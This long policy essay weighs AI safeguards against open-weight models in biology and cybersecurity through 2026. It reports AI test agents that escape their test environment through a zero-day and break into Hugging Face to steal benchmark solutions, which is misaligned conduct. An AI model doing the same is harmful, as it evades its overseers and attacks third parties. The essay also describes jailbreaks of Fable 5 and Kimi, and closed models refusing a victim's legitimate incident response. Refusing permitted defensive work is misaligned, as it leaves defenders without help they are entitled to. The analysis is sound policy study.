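Open models had almost caught up with closed ones on tests of biological knowledge by the summer of 2025. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models that August, it tested what people might achieve by tampering with them. According to Zhang's paper on attackers, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in risky biology. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which were already downloadable, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

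OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it could add new biological capabilities to what was publicly available. Comparable Chinese models made that decision easier to defend, since withholding gpt-oss would have denied an attacker very little. The Chinese models also weaken the case for safeguards on closed models, because by the time OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High, anyone could download a model with roughly as much knowledge of biological topics.

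The laboratory trial makes this less alarming, because most of the novices were not held back by a lack of knowledge. Free access to a knowledgeable model in mid-2025 probably helped beginners little, so the safeguards on closed models probably prevented little. These conclusions may not hold for the stronger models of 2026.

By 2026, AI models differed more in how often they refused risky requests than in ability. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Answering them all makes a model more useful to vaccine researchers as well as attackers, so the result shows a lack of safeguards but does not measure the resulting harm.

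Other open models do refuse, but a determined user can get around the refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6 in the early autumn and got it to offer a plan for a biological attack. Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, and its account doesn't establish whether the plan would have worked. Users can also download models with the refusals already removed. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

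### Safeguards inside the weights

Since filters and account bans don't survive an open release, researchers have tried to make the weights themselves safer, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien et al., 2026) reviews these attempts. In two studies, filtering the data greatly reduced what models knew about risky biology, but OpenAI's researchers found a version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. It is hard to say why the results differ, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

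Filtering training data seems to last longer as a safeguard when it removes a whole field of science than when it targets a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. But removing a whole field also makes the model less useful to biologists. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computation used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Vetting biologists for access doesn't help if the model never learned their field, so the developer would also have to train an unfiltered version for approved users.

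Other researchers train models to resist later tampering. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so these methods can only make removal harder. How much harder is also limited, because nobody would spend more on removing a safeguard than it costs to train a comparable model without one, and that cost falls every year. A safeguard in the weights is therefore temporary too, although it could add months or years of protection after a release, which no filter can do.

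Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Later in 2026, it issued one for open models with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that a developer should act on lower levels of dangerous ability before an open release than before a closed one, because an open release gives up control of the model.

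Tse and colleagues also argue that only well-resourced attackers can run and retrain the largest open models, which concentrates the risk among a few groups. This is a fair point about a lone beginner, but it is less reassuring in biology, where a state programme or a funded laboratory is one of the main worries, and a beginner could pay a hosting company to run the model.

### How long the defences take

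Open models have trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. If a restriction on biology also holds for about six months, only some defences can be put in place in that time.

Respirators are the defence best suited to a short delay. A government can buy them before an attack, store them for years and use them against almost any disease that spreads through the air. Factories can also increase production quickly. 3M doubled its worldwide output of N95 respirators in about two months in early 2020, but hospitals still ran short that year because everyone was ordering at once. A six-month delay would be a good time to order respirators, though a government could equally have ordered them a year earlier.

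Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily for years. Screening acts on a physical step that an attacker may need, so it helps regardless of which AI model the attacker used. One supplier could probably start screening within a few months, but customers can go to one that doesn't screen, and a rule that binds all suppliers takes much longer to put in place.

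The United States has been slow to introduce screening of synthetic DNA orders. In 2024, the government published a framework that would have steered federally funded researchers to suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, a White House order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. During those months, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their biological safeguards and comparable open models came out.

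The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up national wastewater monitoring for outbreaks in September 2020, within the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, but took years to extend it across the country. The system mostly tests for a set list of diseases. To detect a new pathogen, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and produces far more data to interpret.

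Vaccines are the hardest defence to prepare before an attack. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut those eleven months to 100 days. Both timelines start only once scientists have identified the pathogen, so developers can't use the delay before an attack to make a vaccine against an unknown disease. They can use it to build factories and test general methods, which both take years.

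Anthropic can count many of the flaws that people repaired during Project Glasswing, but nobody appears to keep a similar count of what biodefence gained from the months of delay that AI safeguards provided. Most biodefence work also doesn't need a restricted AI model, so defenders had no head start like Firefox's. Governments and health agencies gained time before attackers had better tools, but the delay didn't give these agencies better tools of their own.

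### What a six-month delay might be worth

A delay is worth something if it lowers the chance of an attack while it lasts, even if nobody builds a lasting defence. For illustration, if free access to a model added a 0.1% chance per year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, including a money value for the lives lost, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year, or $500 million over six months. A safeguard that halved the added risk during those months would be worth $250 million.

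The calculation multiplies four numbers:

added yearly chance × damage × length of the delay in years × share of the added risk removed

Changing any one of them changes the result in proportion. In the table, only one changes at a time, and the others stay at their starting values.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance added by free access | 0.1% | 0.01%: $25 million | 1%: $2.5 billion |
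| Damage from an attack | $1 trillion | $100 billion: $25 million | $10 trillion: $2.5 billion |
| Length of the delay | 6 months | 2 weeks: $19 million | 12 months: $500 million |
| Share of the added risk removed | 50% | 10%: $50 million | 90%: $450 million |

The delay is worth about $38,000 with all four inputs at their lower values and $90 billion with all four at their higher values. That range is too wide to determine whether a safeguard is worthwhile, but it does show where the disagreement lies. People can estimate the length of the delay from the releases of open models, and cases like Anthropic's give some evidence of the share of risk removed. The chance and the damage are much harder to estimate, and each can change the answer a hundredfold within the table.

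The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold AI advantage in a future repeat of the Boston trial to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the likelihood of such an outbreak without AI were 0.1% a year, doubling it would add the 0.1% assumed above.

The trial's central estimate was an advantage of 1.4, far below 5, so on this reasoning 0.1% was too high for the models of mid-2025, though it may not be for those of late 2026. The forecasters are also guessing about an event with almost no precedent. Before they knew the trial's results, the experts and forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share.

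The figure of $250 million also depends on the safeguard preventing attacks, and the safeguard is worth much less if it only delays them. Suppose every attacker it stops waits six months and then strikes with an open model. Then there is a 0.025% chance that the safeguard postpones a trillion-dollar loss by half a year. At an interest rate of 4% a year, that delay saves about 2% of the loss, so the safeguard is worth roughly $5 million.

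Whether a six-month delay prevents an attack probably depends on the attacker. A patient state programme would wait, but a disturbed individual may lose interest, run out of money or come to the attention of the police in that time. Safeguards that delay impulsive beginners may therefore prevent more harm than safeguards that delay experts for just as long, provided that beginners could carry out an attack at all.

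A lasting defence would add more value than any plausible extension of the delay. If governments used the six months to agree a DNA screening rule that they would otherwise never have passed, and the rule removed 5% of the added risk for ten years, it would be worth $500 million, twice the value of the delay. But a rule that was coming anyway can't count as a benefit of the delay, and in practice it is hard to know whether a rule would have passed without it.

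### The cost to biologists

Whether $250 million justifies the safeguard depends on what it costs the people it blocks. Suppose it affects 50,000 biologists whose time is worth $100 an hour. The safeguard breaks even if each loses 50 hours over the six months, or about two hours a week. If it affects 500,000 biologists, it breaks even at five hours each, or about 12 minutes a week. These numbers are also assumptions, but they show that a widely used filter can cost as much as it saves even if it delays each user only slightly.

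Counting lost hours misses some losses, because a refusal might keep a researcher from an idea that would have led to a treatment, and nobody would know. But a blocked biologist still gets an answer from an older model, and can also turn to textbooks, colleagues and open models. The better those substitutes are, the less the safeguard hinders either the biologist or an attacker.

Defenders of strict safeguards object to putting the two sides in one sum, because biologists can make up lost hours but nobody can reverse a pandemic. A world that can absorb a thousand separate losses of $1 billion may not cope with one loss of $1 trillion, so a rare catastrophe should count for more than its expected cost. If it counted for three times as much, the delay in the example would be worth $750 million, more than enough to justify a filter that cost biologists $400 million.

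This argument has considerable merit, and it is why Commey adds a separate penalty for irreversible losses when weighing a release. But it applies to any catastrophe someone can describe, however poorly supported its probability. Taken alone, it would also justify restricting the internet, since 6.6% of the novices in Boston completed the core sequence using only the internet. Justifying safeguards on an AI model also requires evidence that the model adds to what people can do with the internet, and for beginners that evidence is still weak.

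Irreversibility is a better argument for caution in publishing a model's weights than for strict filters. A company can loosen or tighten a filter the next day, but Z.ai cannot do that for the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. That supports testing a model's biological abilities before publishing its weights, and withholding them for longer if the tests find dangerous abilities. It is a much weaker reason for a broad filter on a closed model once a comparable open model is available, because that release cannot be undone.

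Vetted access would make safeguards less restrictive for legitimate researchers, and Anthropic favours it because classifiers can't determine a scientist's intentions. Under its proposal, filters would still guard the most dangerous material, while approved users could get access to more. The company would have to check people and institutions and keep records of what they ask, which some laboratories with confidential work won't accept.

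Vetting also leaves out anyone in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, so a vaccine researcher there would presumably not qualify, however good her reasons. She could use a reseller that hides her location. She could also run an open model such as GLM-5.2, and then no one else would know what she asked.

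## Incident responders refused by closed models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated an attack on its own systems, and closed models refused to do much of the work. A security team investigating a break-in has to examine attack code, and it has less time to find an alternative than a biologist blocked by a filter, who can usually try another source the next day.

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-building tasks. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals so that it could measure their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents used a zero-day to reach the internet from the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical report, which dates the attack to 9–13 July and covers about 17,600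 recovered actions. The only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests.

### What the closed models refused

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. To work out which credentials the agents had taken and which of their actions were decoys, its engineers then had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading closed models through their developers' paid services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

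Eleven days later, Hugging Face identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that they "refused a large part of that work", so some requests evidently got through. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one.

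The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, using a compressed version that Nvidia (2026) had published two weeks before the attack. The agents had disguised their traffic by cutting it into pieces, scrambling it with a key and compressing it. GLM-5.2 helped the team undo the disguise, which recovered four times as many secrets as a simple search of the logs had found. The model then decoded most of the agents' hidden commands.

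Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to refusals. It said AI let it do in hours what would usually take days, but that compares AI with manual work. It detected the intrusion in the week beginning Monday 13 July and published its first account, with more than 17,000 events analysed, on Thursday 16 July. The refusals, the switch of models and the main analysis therefore took at most four days, and the refusals alone probably delayed the work by hours.

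Most of that analysis must have come after the attack, because it covered the agents' actions until the security team cut them off. So the refusals probably didn't prolong the break-in. But they delayed the team in learning what the agents had taken, and a company that doesn't know which credentials an intruder holds can't be sure it has replaced the right ones.

Hugging Face could switch to GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published it about three weeks before the attack began. In early June, Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker open model. The release made it easier for attackers to avoid the safeguards on closed models, but it also meant those safeguards hindered Hugging Face less.

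Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, which also avoids sending stolen credentials to another company. That is good advice for a company whose business is running models. A hospital would probably have to pay a hosting company to run one, which would send its logs and passwords outside its own systems.

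The company also has a commercial interest in open models, which it hosts. When it published its disclosure, it didn't know what had attacked it, and suggested a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. The attack actually came from a developer's own test with the safeguards turned down, so it is little evidence of what criminals can get. But in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, The Batch's writer reported that their own team had recently had similar trouble with refusals from closed models.

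### Why a filter can't identify the sender

Someone who wants to know what a piece of hidden attack code does may be its victim. They may also be the attacker, checking that it works. Both would send the same text, so a classifier that screens only the text has nothing to separate them by. It can only estimate how likely the sender is to be an attacker:

odds after the request = odds before it × (how often attackers send it ÷ how often defenders send it)

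Suppose there is one attacker for every 1,000 defenders among a model's security users. If attackers are ten times as likely as defenders to send a certain kind of request, a filter that blocks it refuses 100 defenders for each attacker it stops. Defenders decode hidden attack code at least as often as attackers do, so a filter that blocks those requests refuses at least 1,000 defenders for each attacker. But if attackers are 10,000 times as likely as defenders to ask how much a company would pay to get its stolen files back, ten of every eleven people who ask are attackers.

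A developer might still accept blocking 100 defenders to stop one attacker if the harm were bad enough, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done in biology. Otherwise, to tell the two apart, it needs information that isn't in the request, such as who the customer is, whether they have permission to test a system, and what else the account has been doing.

### An intruder whom the models rarely flagged

In June 2026, OALABS Research, a malware analysis group, described the opposite error in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. A friend of the group had found an intruder using their server to attack other companies, and copied his working files before removing him. The files held more than 1,000 sessions with AI coding agents and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. In all those sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex flagged one policy violation and Claude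 Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

The intruder was not an expert. According to Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he gave the models vague instructions, and they researched targets, wrote exploit code and collected data. He also used the compromised server to edit a CV with his full name on it. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reported that most of the flags came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. Filters should work best on such requests because few defenders make them. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

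Ten flags in more than 1,000 sessions is under 1%, but that figure may make the safeguards look worse than they were, because the intruder stole his copy of Claude from a software developer and the files included some of the developer's harmless sessions. The logs also come from a careless criminal, who may not be typical. Still, wider evidence also suggests that the safeguards are weak. Cisco's security researchers studied other logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online, and found that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models and easily got round their safeguards, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Those hackers were careless too, and one who ran an open model privately would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

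OALABS also ran into several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for reading the intruder's logs. Its editor, a professional malware analyst, argued against tightening the filters because it is unclear whether even people can tell legitimate security testing from an attack.

The OALABS and Hugging Face cases involved different safeguards, so they don't show one filter making both errors. The intruder used models from late 2025, while Hugging Face used the public Claude models of July 2026, whose stricter safeguards might have stopped more of the intruder's requests. Uren thinks the intruder could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own computer. But the intruder was already using Claude in February, when the best open models were weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. A stricter filter might have caused a delay of a few months, which would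 have been of some use to 14 companies.

### How often closed models refuse security work

Few refusal rates are published, and the most detailed come from OpenAI. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained for security work, and expanded its Daybreak programme, which has two levels of vetted access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models without the outer filters, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations the specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out a set of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

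| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, because the model's own training still made it refuse. This is a problem for developers who hope to serve vetted users just by switching off a classifier, and it is why OpenAI trained a separate model.

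OpenAI chose the hardest requests for its test, so the 98.5% refusal rate for ordinary customers doesn't show how often its models refuse requests they should answer. One example asked for a complete tool to decrypt the browser cookies on a Mac without triggering the system's password prompt. A tester might need that, but a thief would too, and most people would want a public model to refuse it. OpenAI didn't measure how often its models refuse someone reading logs after a break-in, which is what Hugging Face was trying to do.

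In a SaferAI test described by The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. The tasks were offensive, so the result shows that Anthropic's safeguards worked as intended on such requests, but it is weak evidence about incident response. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no figure. A useful test would give each company's public model the same few hundred routine tasks, such as decoding malware and writing detection rules, and count the refusals.

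### Vetted access as a remedy

Vetting gives a provider information about the user that the request lacks. In the example above, checking customers might cut the attackers from one per 1,000 defenders to one per 100,000, and a filter could then let through far more requests. Anthropic sells Fable to the public and keeps the less restricted Mythos for vetted users, now under its three-tier scheme. The refusals at Hugging Face came from public models.

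Before the break-in, OpenAI already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as a way to give verified defenders fewer refusals on GPT-5.5. Hugging Face joined only after OpenAI's own agents had attacked it. OpenAI announced that it had joined on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. OpenAI had an unusual reason to help Hugging Face, so this case is weak evidence of how long applicants usually wait. Under OpenAI's published rules, approval is not automatic and buying its products doesn't guarantee it, but the rules give no waiting time. A team that applies on the first day of a four-day attack could easily get its answer too late.

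Access also depends on who is applying. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI let individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments apply for Daybreak Blue. It weighed the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. A large software company will meet that last criterion more easily than a school. Only organisations could apply for Daybreak Red, and the newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, required a further approval. Independent researchers were therefore mostly excluded from the specialised models, as they are from the tier of Anthropic's scheme that allows simulated attacks. Security companies couldn't build Daybreak into products for their customers, though OpenAI directed them to a separate partner programme.

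Approval for Blue reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two GPT-6 models, but the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, kept their standard safeguards unless the customer also had Red. Most vetted defenders therefore got reduced refusals only on older models. Those are probably enough to investigate a break-in, since Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2. The restriction is a bigger handicap for someone searching for flaws before attackers find them with a better model.

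Vetting a user doesn't help if a criminal steals the account. The OALABS intruder was using somebody else's copy of Claude, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes an activist hacker who attacked many victims using stolen access keys. An account with fewer refusals is also more useful to a thief. From 1 September, OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to use hardware security keys, small devices that a thief can't copy over the internet.

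Developers also want to keep records so that they can monitor accounts for misuse. Anthropic began keeping users' data for 30 days on its Mythos-class models for this reason, according to iDNES.cz's *Vláda USA nařídila Anthropicu pozastavit přístup k modelům Fable 5*. But the logs of a break-in contain passwords and customers' information, which a company may not be allowed to store with an outside firm. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September Anthropic introduced a service for businesses that combines automated misuse monitoring with a promise to retain no data. If it works as described, it removes one good reason for defenders to prefer an open model, though they still have to send their data to an outside firm.

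### Could open tools stop millions of attacks?

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or flagging its account. He argued that attackers already use agents without restrictions, and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. According to The Next Web, he also claimed that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated and said the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

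Papadatos is right about the number. An alert system detected the attack on Hugging Face, and engineers ended it by cutting network access. GLM-5.2 only helped explain afterwards what had happened. The agents had got much further than they should have because a configuration mistake gave one shared credential administrator rights over several of the company's internal systems. Each of the millions of other defenders would need hardware, staff who can act on a model's findings, and systems without mistakes like that one, and many have none of these.

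Delangue has a better case on refusals. In this incident, Anthropic's safeguards hindered the victim but not the attackers, who weren't using Claude. One incident can't settle whether the safeguards do more good than harm, since attacks that a filter prevents leave no public record. But it shows a harm that better training of the filter would only partly remove.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, but he offered no way to check the claim. His argument is sound for tasks where an open model is good enough, which seems to include reading attack logs. It doesn't extend to building exploits, where the strongest closed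 models were still well ahead in July.

In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models with abilities comparable to the attackers', according to CBS News. Hugging Face didn't have one, but it reconstructed an attack by GPT-5.6 Sol and a still stronger prototype using an open model several months behind them. Understanding an attack afterward is apparently easier than carrying one out, at least when the victim has good logs.

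If that holds in other cases, developers could keep restricting their newest models and still serve incident responders well by relaxing the filters on slightly older ones. Daybreak Blue does roughly this. Its weakness is that a hospital would have to apply and be approved before anyone broke in.

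## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 was one of the closed models that refused Hugging Face's requests in July 2026. In June, three days after its launch, a US government order had led Anthropic to shut it down for everyone, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. The episode offers some evidence about what a government gains by forcing a model offline, and about whether customers who lose access switch to models that nobody supervises.

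### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing members. By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about this after it asked for feedback, according to *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, a Hindustan Times article based on Politico's reporting.

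Officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Dario Amodei to withdraw the model, but he argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order covering both models. The order, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

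*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, explains the order's two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had advised for years that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

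Accounts of the dispute conflict. David Sacks wrote that officials acted reluctantly after Amodei "refused" to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* gives two versions of the talks. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had tried for nearly 24 hours to win Anthropic's agreement. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had suddenly been given 90 minutes, with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company.

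Reports conflict even on what Lutnick's letter to Anthropic said. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that he gave no reason for the restrictions (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that he cited the risk of foreign military intelligence using the models. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

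There is reason to question the government's motives, because earlier in 2026 it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But retaliation alone is unlikely to explain the suspension, since the warning came from an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, which is why some reports say the suspension lasted 19 days. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

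### What changed while the model was offline

The main technical result was a new classifier, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old safeguards, the changes made over the 18 days improved one narrow part of them.

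Cutting off access to the bypass may not have mattered much, because attackers had substitutes throughout the shutdown. When Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Z.ai added another substitute four days after the order, when it published GLM-5.2.

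Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a report that had embarrassed it, and its account changed slightly. On 12 June it said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. Officials also had about a day to judge whether a bypass that worked on a few flaws would work on many. A short pause to find out would have been defensible, but the rest of the 18 days is harder to justify, because running the same tasks on other models takes little time.

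Anthropic also used the time to draft a scale for judging bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models matched its results. An agreed scale might have prevented the order, though the one Anthropic proposed makes its own failure look minor, which is in its interest.

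Anthropic set up a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock, and promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards for testing. Little of this required the model to be offline, though the order probably made Anthropic act faster, since it considered the behaviour harmless. There appear to be no reports of defenders fixing a software flaw because of the shutdown.

### Who bore the cost

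Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. Companies whose software automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model were worse off. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools for any that sent requests to Fable 5. If access returned under licence, they would also have to work out which of their employees and contractors were foreign nationals. Nobody seems to have estimated the lost work or counted the contracts affected.

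Defenders lost access to the stronger model, Mythos 5. American members of Glasswing went without it for two weeks, about a tenth of the programme's 143-day head start, though they presumably kept Mythos Preview. Foreign members were still waiting for access when the order ended. On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the order "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic" from research and development.

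The stricter filters remained after the order ended. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of about 5% for Fable 5, but that far more legitimate security prompts triggered the filters in their tests. Routine terms such as "impact analysis" were often enough to send a question to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld their private test questions because Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days.

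### Did users move to other models?

The best public data on what developers use comes from OpenRouter, which gives them access to most major models through one account. Qubit's *Megváltozott, hogy mire használjuk az AI-t, és az új helyzet Kínának kedvez* (2026) reported in early July that American models' share of OpenRouter traffic had fallen from 73% to 33% in a year, while Chinese models' share had risen from 17% to 47%. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this looks like the shift that critics of restriction warn about.

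The dates suggest that something other than the suspension gave Chinese models their lead on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week ending 22 November was the 30th in a row in which they led, so the first ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before the order. The lead also kept growing long after Fable 5 returned. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens against 21.8 trillion for American ones in the week to 13 September, and about 87 trillion against 19 trillion in the week to 11 October.

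Price explains much of this. Among OpenRouter's ten most used models in July, the most expensive, Claude Opus, cost 139 times as much per output token as the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026). Anthropic's share of tokens had fallen from 29.1% to 13.3% in a year, but it still collected more than half of spending on the platform. Customers seem to have moved their bulk work to cheaper models and kept paying Anthropic for work where quality mattered.

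The shutdown may have contributed to the growth of GLM-5.2 on Vercel, a platform for software developers. The model's daily traffic there rose about 27-fold in its first week, which was probably while Fable 5 was offline. But a new model's traffic starts near zero, and GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as the closed models it was competing with, which could also explain the growth. OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from Anthropic. For them, the easiest replacement for Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, which they could use on the same account and under the same monitoring.

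Individual companies' reasons are clearer. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports the moves by Revolut, an online bank, and SAP, a software company, and OhmyNews reports those by Coinbase and Airbnb.

| Who moved | New models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revolut, for 2,000 engineers | Chinese open-weight models | Price: coding costs fell by 90% |
| Coinbase, for its engineers | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 | Price: AI costs halved |
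| SAP, for some products | Cheaper open-weight models | Price |
| Airbnb, for customer service | Alibaba's Qwen | Speed and price |
| Hugging Face, to investigate the July attack | GLM-5.2 | Refusals by closed models |
| Hacktron, for security testing | Open models | Refusals by closed models |

Revolut left both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which the June order did not cover. Restriction does shift demand, but the clear cases are security teams whose work the filters block. These teams are a small part of the market, but they are also the customers developers most want on a supervised service, because they defend other people or because some turn out to be attackers.

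### Saxe's case for wide access

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe called the outcome disastrous. He starts from the claim that attackers were already winning. During his long career in security, testers his employers hired to break in succeeded alarmingly often. He reasons that if attackers had been short of unknown flaws to exploit, AI would have caused a surge of break-ins, but he had seen none by June.

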